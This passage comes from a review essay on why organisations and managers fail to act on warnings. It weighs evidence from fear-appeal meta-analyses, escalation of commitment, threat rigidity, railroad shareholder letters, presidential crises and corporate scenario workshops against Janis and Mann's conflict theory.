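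Kok, Peters and others argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that the sound evidence does not show that fear appeals have positive effects, and that people with low efficacy react defensively. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that frightening messages do change behaviour in laboratory studies.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy separately. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people they could carry out the action made almost no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without).

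| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of fear (*d*) when efficacy was high or the message affirmed it | Effect when efficacy was low or the message didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people; attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies; behaviour only | 0.31 | No effect found |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people; intentions and behaviour | 0.35 (response efficacy) | 0.18 (response efficacy) |

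The results differ less than one would expect from the dispute over them. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from assuming that people who aren't told about a remedy have no hope. Smokers who are told only that smoking kills keep their existing beliefs about quitting, and many believe that it works. The effects of 0.21 and 0.18 therefore come partly from people who were already hopeful.

A better test is to tell some people that the remedy is poor. Smerecnik and Ruiter told some participants that condoms prevent HIV infection and others that infection is possible even with a condom. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, raising the threat increased people's intentions by 0.76 with the encouraging message and had no clear effect with the discouraging one (−0.19). Each comparison had only 30 people.

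Other results are less clear. Bigsby and Albarracín still found an average effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the remedy. They found only one paper, by Wurtele and Maddux, that varied the two kinds of efficacy independently. In that experiment, which used messages urging women to exercise, the threat had its largest effect (1.42) on those who received no statement about efficacy.

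By the end of the exchange over the 2018 paper, both sides agreed that fear has at best a small effect on people with low efficacy, unless something raises their efficacy. The evidence supports this, but it does not establish that frightened people with low efficacy stop thinking about the threat, because these experiments mostly record whether people accept the advice. Someone who rejects the advice may have stopped thinking about the threat, or may have thought about it carefully and disagreed.

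The result that best supports conflict theory is that response efficacy mattered and self-efficacy apparently did not. If boards resemble the people in these experiments, a warning should do more good when it comes with evidence that some alternative works than when it comes with assurances that the management team is capable.

Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a frightening appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

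### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid a dilemma by not finding out about it. In *Coping with Impending Stress*, people who might receive a shock could either watch for cues that predicted it or listen to piped music. They generally chose to watch for the cues, especially when they could avoid the shock, and still showed some preference for information when they could not. Watching for the cues left them more agitated than listening to the music did.

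These people accepted some extra anxiety to get a warning, and they valued the warning more when they could use it. This fits the idea that hope makes people more willing to face a threat. It also suggests that people don't usually avoid information about danger, at least when the danger is to themselves and will arrive within minutes whether or not they look.

People seem less curious when the harm would fall on somebody else. In an experiment published in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. The choice also determined whether a stranger got $5 or $1. When people could see that taking $6 would leave the stranger with $1, about three-quarters took $5. Other people had to click a button to see the stranger's payoffs, and 44% didn't click it, even though it was free.

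Nobody in that experiment was under threat, so it isn't evidence of defensive avoidance in Janis and Mann's sense. The people who didn't click kept an excuse for taking the $6. A company whose product may injure its customers could have the same reason not to commission a study, and its managers could feel calm about it.

### Holding on to a failing course

Managers may keep putting money into a strategy after it starts to go wrong, which researchers call *escalation of commitment*. Brockner (1992) describes the situation as one in which people who have invested money, time or even their identity in a goal receive bad news about their progress.

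In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students decided which of two divisions of a company should get money for research. They then learned how the division had performed and divided a second sum between the two. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had made the first decision themselves gave it more than students who had taken over from somebody else. In conflict theory, this would be a result of commitment to the present course, but a simpler explanation is that people don't like to admit a mistake.

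Personal responsibility is only one possible cause. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) used meta-analysis to compare the causes that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years. They sorted them into four groups: the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressure and the structure of the organisation. This grouping is useful because a remedy for one kind of cause may not address another. A new chief executive, for example, has no past decision to defend but still has to decide what to do with a half-built factory.

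Money that people have already spent and can't recover, such as the cost of a half-built factory, also influences what they do next. Researchers have found clear evidence of this across 98 measured effects. The strength of the effect depends on whether people are deciding to use something they have already bought or to finish something they have started.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied ways to reduce escalation of commitment in a bank's commercial lending. Monitoring lending officers more closely and giving the decision to a different officer both reduced it. But some officers resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating when the bank was likely to intervene, and then increased their commitment to that borrower.

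This finding is a problem for any organisation that wants warnings to trigger action automatically. If a poor rating brings in a supervisor, the person who assigns ratings has a reason not to give one. The bank would have done better to have somebody else assign the ratings.

Escalation experiments study decisions made later than most responses to a warning. The students in Staw's experiment had already seen bad results, while the meter company in the earlier example is still making money. The experiments help explain why a company might persist once sales have fallen, but they are less useful for explaining why it failed to act on the forecast.

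### Asking people how they decide

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they procrastinate or pass the buck, for example with the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire, which Leon Mann and colleagues published in 1997. They tested 31 statements on about 2,000 students in six countries and kept the 22 that fitted four scales: vigilance, hypervigilance, buck-passing and procrastination.

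People who agree that they leave decisions to others tend to agree with similar statements, which is evidence that the statements belong together. This pattern doesn't show whether they leave more decisions to others than their colleagues do. To check that, a researcher would have to watch them or ask the colleagues.

The questionnaire has two further problems as a test of conflict theory. It measures a person's habits, but under the theory the same person responds differently to different warnings, depending on their beliefs about risk, hope and time. A director who scores high on vigilance could still avoid a decision that frightens her. Also, if Wright and colleagues are right that managers don't recognise these patterns in themselves, the people who avoid decisions most may be the least able to report it.

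The original questionnaire is better suited to comparing groups, such as students in different countries, than to assessing a single board. A researcher studying a board could adapt the questions to one decision, ask them soon after the warning arrived, and compare the answers with the minutes.

### From students to boards

About half the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis included people aged 18 to 22, and 80% of the messages were about health. Frightening messages about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.06 across 11 comparisons for messages about the environment or society. The studies differed in other ways too, but a threat to a company resembles a threat to society more than it resembles cancer, because the harm is shared and no single person can prevent it with a simple step such as making a medical appointment.

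The experiments are also short. Tannenbaum and colleagues report the timing for 244 samples, and in 194 of them researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message. An organisation can take years to change its strategy, and the fear may fade long before the first new product is ready.

Nearly all this work concerns people deciding alone, whereas members of a management team argue, defer to one another and bargain. Experimenters can study groups of students, but those students will not have spent years building the business they are discussing.

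Laboratory experiments are especially poor at producing two of the behaviours that conflict theory describes, procrastination and buck-passing. A student in an hour-long session can answer too soon or dismiss a message, but usually can't ask for another report next quarter or refer the question to the parent company. To observe procrastination and buck-passing in full, researchers have to follow real organisations for months or years.

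## Statistical and archival studies of firms and governments

Company accounts, shareholder letters and government archives cover many years, long enough for a researcher to see an organisation put off a decision. But threats don't strike organisations at random. Bad management may both get a firm into trouble and make it respond badly, in which case the trouble didn't cause the bad response. Researchers who read old records usually know how things turned out, which can bias their interpretation. The data may also leave out firms that failed, which are the ones most likely to have ignored a warning.

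### Whether threat makes organisations rigid

DeBode and colleagues reviewed the research on threat rigidity theory. They recommend that researchers study which circumstances strengthen or weaken the effect, and follow it over time and across individuals, groups and organisations.

The theory makes claims about all three levels, and evidence about one may not apply to another. A frightened manager may read fewer reports while the firm hires consultants and collects more. Following firms over time matters because a single survey of firms in trouble can't show whether the threat made them rigid or they were already rigid and got into trouble for that reason.

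Researchers can get round this problem by finding an outside event that threatens some firms but not similar ones. For example, a court might make it easier for engineers in one region to leave for a competitor, so that firms there suddenly risk losing what those engineers know. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, used a quasi-natural experiment of this general kind and followed firms over time. They found that the threat of losing knowledge can make firms' research and development less dynamic. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey could provide, but a firm that fears losing its engineers may not behave like one whose main product is going out of date.

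The kind of threat seems to matter. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* separated the aspects of a threat that threat rigidity theory emphasises from those that prospect theory emphasises, much as George and colleagues later recommended. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted but opportunities did not, so a firm's response to opportunities is a poor guide to its response to threats.

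Staw and colleagues accepted that rigidity can help, and a later review, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* (2014), makes the same point. To show that rigidity did harm, a researcher therefore has to show that the habitual response no longer suited the situation, which is easier to see in hindsight.

### When results fall below target

The behavioural theory of the firm, in which a missed target prompts a search for solutions, has led to far more statistical studies because researchers can calculate shortfalls from published accounts.

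*Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2018) combined 154 studies from three decades and found stronger evidence that performance affects search than that it affects what firms change. This fits the distinction between noticing a problem and revising a strategy. For example, a disappointing year may lead a firm to commission a study but not to close a factory.

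The effects are small. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (2019), an enlarged version of the analysis, reports average effects from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the target, the type of response and the kind of firm. If these figures are read as correlations, even the largest accounts for only about 1% of the variation between firms. Knowing that a firm missed its target therefore does very little to predict how it will respond.

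Some of the apparent search may only reflect falling sales, because researchers often measure search as spending on research and development divided by sales. A firm that spends £10 million on research and sells £200 million of goods has a ratio of 5%. If its sales fall to £160 million and its research budget stays the same, the ratio rises to 6.25%, and the firm appears to have responded to its problems without having done anything new.

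Xue, Chen and Wu (2023), in *Performance feedback and firms' strategic actions*, combined 101 studies covering about 1.6 million observations from more than 18 countries. They found that firms generally took more strategic action, such as entering a market or buying a company, both when they performed below target and when they performed above it. Falling short gives a firm a problem to solve, but success can also prompt action because it leaves money to spend. Both relationships were much stronger in countries that give managers more discretion, which suggests that some firms keep their strategy because their managers aren't free to change it.

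Studies disagree about whether struggling firms take more risks. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), a meta-analysis of 113 studies, attributes much of the disagreement to differences in the type of feedback, the type of action and the firm's circumstances. Size appears to be one such circumstance. In a 2006 study of Japanese shipbuilders, Pino Audia and Henrich Greve found that small firms expanded their factories less when they fell below target. Large firms did not cut back in this way, and on some measures expanded more. A large firm can survive a failed factory, but the same shortfall may bring a small firm close enough to bankruptcy that it fears taking any risk.

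A related problem is that bankrupt firms stop publishing accounts. If struggling firms make bold bets and half of them go bankrupt, a researcher who studies only the survivors will conclude that bold bets work. Researchers can avoid this error by including every firm up to the year it closed, but they then need to know why it closed.

These studies are also less informative about warnings than they appear. Researchers who rely on profit statistics will miss a profitable firm that took a warning seriously, unless they also know when the warning came.

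### Newspapers that spent more and changed less

Threat rigidity theory predicts that organisations under threat will fall back on familiar responses, while many researchers take prospect theory to predict bold ones. Clark Gilbert suggested in 2005 that both can happen in the same firm at once.

Gilbert studied how eight American newspaper organisations responded to the internet, and divided inertia into two parts. *Resource rigidity* is a failure to change what the organisation spends money on, as when a newspaper won't pay for a website. *Routine rigidity* is a failure to change how the organisation works, as when a newspaper pays for a website but uses it to display pages it has already printed.

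Newspaper managers gave the internet little money while they saw it mainly as an opportunity. Once they came to see it as a serious threat to the newspaper, they invested more, sometimes heavily. But the same fear made them tighten control, experiment less and run the new business like the old one. Their websites tended to reproduce the newspaper, even though the internet allowed products that no newspaper could print.

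This helps to reconcile the earlier findings. A threatened firm will appear to act boldly if a researcher counts its spending, but to become rigid if the researcher looks at who makes decisions and how people work. For example, the parking-meter company might spend half its profits on a payment app, which would look like a revision of strategy in its accounts. But if it put the head of meter sales in charge and designed the app to sell more meters, drivers would notice little difference.

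Gilbert's remedy was to put the new business in a separate unit. Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, followed one newspaper organisation over time and found that views of digital publishing as a threat and as an opportunity could coexist within it. The parent company can fear the internet enough to pay for the unit, while the unit's staff can treat the internet as an opportunity.

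Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and colleagues repeated Gilbert's work, this time with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies, and partly disagreed with him. According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of their paper by the business school ESCP, they concluded that "threat" and "opportunity" each mix two beliefs: whether managers expect to gain or lose from the change, and how much control they think they have over it. Managers who expected a loss released money only when they felt moderately in control. Managers who expected a worthwhile gain could also release money if they felt in control, whereas in Gilbert's account only a sense of threat would lead them to do so.

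The finding about control resembles conflict theory's prediction about hope. Managers who expect a loss and feel powerless have no reason to invest, because they don't think spending will help. Those who feel fully in control may see no urgency. This is only one interpretation, since control and hope are different, but it suggests that managers will invest more in response to a frightening report if it also shows what the firm could still influence.

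Both sets of evidence come from case studies, so the order of events matters. A publisher who has just spent millions on a website has a reason to describe the internet as a grave threat, so interviews held afterwards would make it look as if the fear had caused the spending. Board papers from before the decision would be better evidence. The evidence on separate units has a similar problem, because a parent company willing to give a new business independence may also be more flexible in other ways.

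### Two railroads and fifty letters

To avoid relying on memory, Barr, Stimpert and Huff (1992), in *Cognitive Change, Strategic Action, and Organizational Renewal*, studied two railroads, the Chicago and North Western and the Rock Island, through documents the companies wrote at the time. Both operated in the American Midwest, were about the same size and carried similar freight. Between 1949 and 1973, railroads' share of traffic among the major carriers fell from 58.4% to 38.4%, while trucks' share rose from 13.8% to 22.6%. The Rock Island went bankrupt in the mid-1970s, while the North Western was still in business when the paper was published.

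The researchers took the annual letters to shareholders from both companies, 50 in all, and picked out every claim that one thing affected another. One such claim might be that freak weather had delayed the opening of the Great Lakes to ships, which had held back shipments of iron ore. They turned these claims into maps of concepts joined by arrows, then looked for changes in the maps from year to year. Two coders agreed on about 93% of their decisions.

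In 1951 the two companies explained their troubles in much the same way. About 60% of the concepts in the Rock Island's map, and half of those in the North Western's, were about the weather, the government and the economy.

The North Western's map changed sharply in 1956, when 21 of its 30 concepts were things the company could influence, such as productivity, management and costs. In early letters, the company had treated higher freight rates as the way to raise revenue, but by 1958 it argued that it needed lower rates to compete with trucks and barges, and therefore lower costs. It also planned more maintenance and began to cut back its unprofitable passenger trains.

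The Rock Island's map did not change in this way until 1964. By then the company had nearly run out of money, and years of postponed maintenance had left its property in poor condition. It now planned to merge with a stronger railroad, the Union Pacific. By 1970 every concept in its map was about the merger or staying solvent until it went through.

Managers at the failing company, the Rock Island, noticed that their industry was changing sooner than Barr and colleagues had expected, but they fitted the threat into what they already believed. The company's 1950 letter already discussed competition from trucks, airlines, barges and pipelines, but blamed nearly all of it on government regulation. From 1954 the company described its loss of traffic as temporary, and between 1957 and 1961 competition disappeared from its maps altogether.

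In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, an exploratory study of six pharmaceutical firms, Barr and Huff (1997) consider differing beliefs about cause and effect a plausible reason why firms facing the same change respond at different times. If they are right, giving managers more data about a threat may achieve little unless somebody also challenges how the managers explain it.

#### Was the Rock Island avoiding the problem?

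The Rock Island's letters seem to show two forms of defensive avoidance. Calling the decline temporary resembles bolstering, and asking the government to fix it resembles buck-passing. However, there are good reasons to doubt this interpretation.

Managers making excuses usually blame bad results on outside events and take credit for good ones. The Rock Island also credited its good years to outside events, such as bumper harvests and a strong economy, which suggests that its managers really believed they had little influence over their results. The government did control much of what they wanted to change, including freight rates and mergers. A letter to shareholders is also meant to reassure investors and perhaps to influence politicians, so it is poor evidence of what worried anyone in private.

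The companies' profits can be used to test another theory. The table gives operating income as a percentage of revenue, based on figures that Barr and colleagues reprint.

| Year | North Western | Rock Island |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 2.3 | 16.0 |
| 1953 | 4.3 | 19.3 |
| 1956 (North Western's map shifts) | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| 1960 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 1964 (Rock Island's map shifts) | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 1968 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
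| 1973 | 5.3 | −5.5 |

At first, the Rock Island was by far the more profitable company. Barr and colleagues suggest that its early prosperity hid the industry's decline, as the behavioural theory of the firm would predict. This explanation fits the early 1950s better than the years that followed. By 1960 the Rock Island's profit margin had fallen to about a fifth of its 1953 level, yet its letters did not change for another four years. The managers may have done little to look for solutions, despite such a large shortfall against the company's past performance, because they expected it to end without their help.

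The figures also suggest that superior thinking only partly explains the North Western's improvement. The company was earning almost nothing in 1956, so its managers had a more urgent reason to reconsider. Poor results may have led to better thinking, rather than the other way round. The improvement was also slow. Costs stayed high through the 1950s despite the new plans, and the company lost money in 1969.

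Both companies' maps also changed in the year a new chairman arrived. Ben Heineman, a corporate lawyer with little experience of railroads, took over the North Western in 1956. Jervis Langdon, who joined the Rock Island in 1964, had 34 years in the industry and had helped to plan another weak railroad's merger with a stronger one. In both cases, the new strategy resembled what the new chairman already believed. Barr and colleagues count two other changes of leader at the Rock Island that brought no major change of strategy, so a new leader is not enough by itself. But the changes in the letters may have come more from replacing the chairman than from managers changing their minds.

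There is some evidence that the North Western's rethinking began earlier. By 1954 the company was comparing itself unfavourably with competitors in its letters and proposing to drop unprofitable routes. The rethinking also continued after 1956. The company bought two chemical businesses to offset the ups and downs of rail traffic, adopted growth as a goal in 1968 and had retreated to a more cautious goal by 1973. The Rock Island, by contrast, moved from one fixed explanation to another and showed few signs of experimenting in between.

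Unlike most research of this kind, the study includes a company that failed. But the researchers chose the two railroads because they already knew what had happened to each. The coders followed written rules but could see which company's letters they were reading. Because the study compares only one pair, any other difference between the companies could also explain the result. The Rock Island's bet on a merger might look sensible today if regulators had approved it quickly.

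### Whether careful decisions turn out better

The railroads changed at different speeds, but their letters show little about how well their managers weighed the alternatives. In 1987 Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth examined that question for governments by studying 19 international crises that American presidents faced between the Second World War and the early 1970s. They turned Janis and Mann's seven criteria for vigilance into seven symptoms of a poor decision, including failing to consider alternatives, searching badly for information and making no contingency plans.

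The researchers read respected histories of each crisis and counted the symptoms. Outside experts separately judged how each crisis had turned out for American interests and for international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to have worse outcomes on both measures, with correlations of a little over 0.6. That is a strong relationship, but with only 19 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

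Herek, Janis and Huth had rated the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 among the best-handled crises. David Welch objected in 1989, arguing from newer evidence that the Kennedy administration's deliberations had been much poorer than this rating implied. If he was right, the crisis ended well despite a defective process. Herek, Janis and Huth replied that Welch's reassessment contained major errors, and they stood by their rating.

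One disputed case cannot overturn a pattern found across 19, but it does weaken confidence in the ratings. Historians have studied the Cuban missile crisis more closely than almost any other, yet experts using the same seven criteria reached very different conclusions about it. Ratings of less well-documented crises are probably no more reliable.

Historians also know how a crisis ended before they start writing, so they may describe a successful president as thorough and an unsuccessful one as careless. Having separate experts judge the outcome does not solve this problem. Barry Staw showed how easily it happens in a 1975 experiment. He had groups of students forecast a company's sales and earnings, then told them at random that they had done well or badly. Those told they had done well described their group as more cohesive and more open to change, although the groups had not really differed.

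A third factor, the difficulty of the crisis, could also produce the correlation. A president who has days to think and faces an opponent who wants a way out can decide more carefully than one who has hours and faces an opponent who wants a war. The easier crisis would probably have ended better anyway.

#### Top management teams

In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson and colleagues (1998) found a similar pattern in companies. They examined the leadership of seven large American firms, each once when it was succeeding and once when it was failing. Raters read published accounts of each team and sorted a set of statements about group behaviour by how well each statement described the team. The researchers then compared the results with two idealised descriptions, one of a vigilant team and one of a team suffering from groupthink, whose members put agreement first.

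The successful teams resembled the vigilant ideal and the failing teams resembled the groupthink pattern, but the successful teams also showed some of the features that groupthink theory associates with failure. A team with a forceful leader, for instance, may still be able to examine its options properly.

Comparing each company with itself rules out explanations based on lasting differences between companies, but it doesn't remove hindsight bias. Business journalists tend to call a chief executive decisive while profits are rising and domineering once they fall, and the raters had to work from such accounts. Groupthink could also be a result of a company's decline rather than its cause, because directors whose company is losing money may close ranks and stop listening to critics.

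The evidence supports at most a moderate link between how carefully a decision is made and how well it turns out, and hindsight has probably exaggerated that link. Neither study shows that careful decisions are useless, and it would be surprising if they were. A better study would use meeting minutes to rate the decision process before anyone knew the result.

### Preparing early and profiting later

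A 2018 study by René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum came closer to that design. They assessed companies' *corporate foresight* in 2008, meaning their methods for spotting and interpreting changes in their surroundings, and then looked at how the companies had performed by 2015.

The researchers estimated how much foresight each company needed, given how complex and changeable its surroundings were. They called a company "vigilant" if its foresight matched that need, rather than assuming that more is always better. A salt producer with a few loyal customers might therefore count as vigilant with one analyst, while a phone manufacturer with fifty analysts might not.

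Rohrbeck and Kum use the term differently from Janis and Mann. They measured a company's capacity to receive warnings, which is useful but comes before the point at which defensive avoidance would begin. A company can have the right number of analysts and a board that refuses to discuss their reports. The Rock Island noticed its competitors early and still failed.

Vigilant companies had profits 33% higher than average in 2015, and their market value had grown 200% more. The researchers had rated the companies' foresight seven years earlier, so they could not have adjusted the ratings to fit the results. This is an advantage over the studies of crises and management teams.

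The gap in time does not rule out reverse causation, though. A company that was already well run and profitable in 2008 could afford a good foresight team, and might have done well without it. To check this, a researcher would have to compare companies that started with similar profits and growth. The study also has no 2015 results for companies that went bankrupt or were bought before then. It understates the value of foresight if badly prepared companies disappeared more often, but overstates it if well-prepared companies also disappeared, perhaps because they had spent heavily preparing for changes that never happened.

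## Cases of scenario workshops inside companies

Accounts and shareholder letters rarely catch managers while they are still making up their minds, but records of scenario exercises sometimes do.

Because most published cases are success stories, *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* recommends careful study of failures. George Wright of Durham Business School has co-written three case studies that use conflict theory, two of which describe failures.

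### How a scenario exercise works

The three exercises followed much the same plan. If the parking-meter company from the earlier example tried one, it would go roughly like this:

1. *Set the question.* The directors agree on what they need to know, such as how many meters to make over the next ten years.
2. *Interview each manager in private.* The interviewer promises anonymity and asks about seven things: the manager's background and role, the three issues of the coming decade on which they most want information, how those issues would develop if things went well, how they would develop if things went badly, the landmark events in the company's history, the major decisions ahead, and the manager's own epitaph.
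3. *Report the answers back.* The facilitator removes the names, groups the remarks by theme and shows them to the team, so that the managers can see where they disagree.
4. *Bring in an outsider.* Scenario planners call this person a "remarkable person", meaning somebody who knows the subject but doesn't share the team's assumptions. The meter company might invite an executive from a payments firm.
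5. *List the driving forces.* The team works out which outside forces could affect the company and how they influence one another. It also separates developments that are practically certain from those that could go either way.
6. *Build the scenarios.* One common method is to choose two uncertain forces with large effects and combine their extremes. Drivers might take to phone payment quickly or slowly, and cities might run street parking themselves or hand it to private operators. That makes four futures, and the team writes a story about how each could come about.
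7. *Test the strategy.* The team asks how the present strategy and each alternative would do in every scenario. Planners call a strategy robust if it does tolerably well in all of them.

The model timetable in O'Keefe and Wright's *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions* (2010) covers ten weeks and includes about four and a half days of meetings.

According to conflict theory, an exercise like this should help if the team finds an alternative that works. If it finds none, the theory predicts defensive avoidance, because the scenarios will have made the danger harder to deny without giving the team a way to deal with it.

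### Beta Co: no option survived

Beta Co's nine senior managers were worried before their exercise began. One thought that new technology could make the main product obsolete, but could not say whether this would happen in 2005, 2010 or 2015. Another feared that a major customer might leave. Moving into other businesses also looked risky. The company's latest experimental venture had been slow and humbling, and one manager described the team as "talented amateurs" in the fields it might enter.

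Some of the managers were already leaving the decision to the board or saying there was no hurry. One of them, who had joined the company partly to help it diversify, now thought diversification might be unnecessary if Beta Co came to dominate its existing market within two or three years.

The workshops made the managers' position look worse. In building their scenarios, the managers treated as certain several technological changes that would eventually replace the main product. They then devised alternative strategies, but none worked well across the scenarios, so the company carried on as before. Wright and colleagues compare the exercise to rubbing salt into a wound that the managers' earlier avoidance had superficially healed.

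Hodgkinson and Wright, who ran the exercise, mainly blame defensive avoidance and think the chief executive made it worse. O'Keefe and Wright add that she had a strong need for control and that the scenarios undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future.

But if every alternative failed the test, keeping the strategy while looking for something better was defensible. The interviews held before the workshops are better evidence of avoidance. Managers who believed their main product was dying still knew little about their customers, and one guessed they "ought to be doing other things" to protect themselves.

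### ABC Co: a new role for a bottling company

ABC Co blended, stored and bottled Scotch whisky for a drinks group and for outside customers. Its managers were far more relaxed than Beta Co's, and their main aim was to bottle 25% more. *Rigidities of imagination in scenario planning* (Burt and Nair, 2020) describes workshops at a Scotch whisky producer that appear to be the same ones, since several of the managers' remarks match those from ABC Co almost word for word. By Burt and Nair's count, only 5% of the interview comments concerned possible threats. When the managers saw how few weaknesses they had mentioned, they wondered whether this was healthy or complacent.

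The managers soon began to worry about short-notice orders also, which ABC Co accepted because it prided itself on flexibility. After an outsider questioned them about how the company created value, they began to see that these orders forced them to keep changing the production schedule and to pay for large stocks of empty bottles, labels and caps. The company was carrying risks for both its customers and its suppliers, and one manager was depressed to realise that "we are being stuffed by our customers".

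The scenarios suggested that this would get worse. Supermarkets were using checkout data to learn who bought what, while ABC Co had almost no contact with the people who drank the whisky. Burt and Nair explain that the managers had believed whisky was scarce and that this gave producers power, although their plants were running at half capacity. The company had also sold surplus whisky to supermarkets, which bottled it under their own labels and started a price war.

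The managers proposed to the group's board that ABC Co run the supply chain for the whole group, taking orders, tracking them electronically and planning production around them. About 18 months later, the director of whisky operations reported that the company had made the change.

This was a real revision of strategy, because ABC Co took on different work. Both management teams answered to a board. Beta Co's managers engaged in buck-passing by saying that the decision belonged to their board, whereas ABC Co's managers worked out what they wanted and then asked their board for permission.

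It is less clear that the new role helped the company. Wright and colleagues judge only that it seemed likely to improve the company's chances of survival in the futures its managers had imagined. Profits over the next few years would be a better test than their judgement.

Burt and Nair credit the change to "unlearning", meaning that the managers let go of the belief that "whisky is king". The case resembles that of the Rock Island railroad, whose managers noticed their competitors early but fitted them into an old explanation. If Burt and Nair are right, ABC Co's managers mainly had to correct a mistaken view of their industry, and fear played little part.

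### Alpha-a: the directors who withdrew

Alpha-a made electronic units that monitor and adjust engines. At the end of 2004, its largest customer forecast that it would need 5,000 units a month in 2006. Alpha-a's parent company planned to raise more than $34 million to increase capacity from about 20,000 units a year to about 100,000. This would be the largest investment in its thirty-year history.

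The case for expansion was poor. Most of the data in the investment prospectus came from the same customer, and the prospectus implied that Alpha-a would control 87% of the world market for its product. It left out how competitors might respond. Alpha-a had not covered its costs since 1998. When the usual investors would not provide the money, the board decided in May 2005 to sell the group's most profitable division, partly to pay for the expansion.

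Meanwhile the customer kept changing its forecast. By August 2005, it had predicted 4,200, 3,000, 3,675 and 2,700 units a month. The company then began a scenario exercise. It had already decided to expand, so the exercise was only to settle by how much.

Of the six directors interviewed, all but the chief executive described the current course as risky. The finance director called the company a "one trick pony", and the strategy director thought the chief executive was the obstacle to a good future.

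In October the facilitators circulated a 22-page report of the directors' anonymous remarks. The five critics could now see that they were not alone, but they did not join forces. Three of them dropped out of the exercise, and so did the chief executive. Only the strategy director and the chief technology officer attended the next workshop.

They and others built four scenarios, based on whether the economy grew or stalled and whether European legislation helped or hindered high-technology manufacturing. The expansion did badly in these scenarios, and other options did better. By January 2006 the finance and strategy directors had left the company, and it had in effect demoted the chief technology officer and the engineering director.

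The customer then refused to sign a contract, and later said it wanted no more units. Alpha-a halted the expansion and lost about $7 million in deposits on equipment. The customer came back for a limited number of units after its other suppliers failed, but by then the chief executive's resignation had been announced and engineers were leaving for other jobs.

#### Avoidance or self-protection

O'Keefe and Wright believe the directors withdrew because continuing would have meant questioning the whole expansion, including the sale of the profitable division. They also find procrastination, buck-passing and bolstering in the interviews. Some of this evidence is weak. For example, they treat phrases such as "we need to" as signs of procrastination, but one of the seven interview questions is about major decisions ahead, and anybody who answers it will talk about things the company hasn't done.

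A simpler explanation is that directors kept quiet because they feared for their jobs. The sale was about to shrink the group, and the engineering director had said the group had too many chiefs. Six people who work together can often guess who made an anonymous remark. A director who kept quiet may have fully understood the danger but decided that speaking up would only get them dismissed.

O'Keefe and Wright take this possibility seriously, and even conclude that unconscious processes can't explain the inertia because the pressure for change was so obvious to everyone. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their use of conflict theory, since they treat its coping patterns as unconscious.

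The chief executive may have seen no serious risk in expanding, in which case conflict theory would classify the response as unconflicted adherence rather than defensive avoidance. More evidence of danger might then have helped, whereas the other directors already had plenty of evidence but lacked the power to act on it.

O'Keefe and Wright wonder whether they should have kept the interview report to themselves and gone straight to building scenarios, so that the directors could develop a shared view gradually. This might have kept more of the directors involved, but it would not have given them more influence with the parent company, where the chief executive was the only person from Alpha-a on the executive board.

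### What the interviews at Beta Co and ABC Co show

Wright and colleagues wanted to know why ABC Co's managers had faced their problems when Beta Co's had not. They sorted remarks from the interviews held before each exercise into categories based on conflict theory. The table gives the share of the sorted remarks in each category.

| What the remark indicated | Beta Co | ABC Co |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course is a serious risk | 12% | 23% |
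| Staying on course is not a serious risk | 0% | 40% |
| Changing course is a serious risk | 10% | 0% |
| A better strategy is a realistic hope | 0% | 10% |
| A better strategy is not a realistic hope | 16% | 1% |
| Procrastination | 16% | 2% |
| Buck-passing | 6% | 7% |
| Bolstering | 11% | 4% |
| Poor search for information or poor contingency planning | 29% | 13% |

Procrastination, buck-passing and bolstering together made up 33% of the remarks at Beta Co and 13% at ABC Co. Wright and colleagues infer that Beta Co's managers had already recognised a dilemma and begun to avoid it, while ABC Co's managers had not yet recognised one and so could still think clearly about what the scenarios revealed. If they are right, a facilitator could use the interviews to judge in advance whether a team will benefit from a scenario exercise.

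The figures on hope fit conflict theory well, since Beta Co's managers expressed no hope and avoided the problem. The rest of the comparison is less convincing.

#### Problems with the coding

Wright and colleagues could have categorised several remarks differently. One Beta Co manager thought that the business would still be serviceable in 20 years' time. They counted this as procrastination, but it could just as well mean that the manager saw no serious risk in staying on course. When ABC Co's managers made similarly optimistic remarks, such as that the company was in a good position, the researchers often classed these as "not a serious risk". Part of the difference between 0% and 40% may therefore come from how they sorted the remarks.

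The same category at ABC Co contains remarks that don't seem to belong there. One manager pointed out that either of the company's two main customers could be taken over and move its bottling elsewhere, which sounds like a serious risk.

The percentages also depend on one another, because each company's add up to 100. ABC Co's managers made so many remarks about the safety of their position that every other category shrank as a share of the total. Without those remarks, the three forms of avoidance would make up about 22% at ABC Co, much closer to Beta Co's 33%. Buck-passing was about equally common at both companies even with those remarks included.

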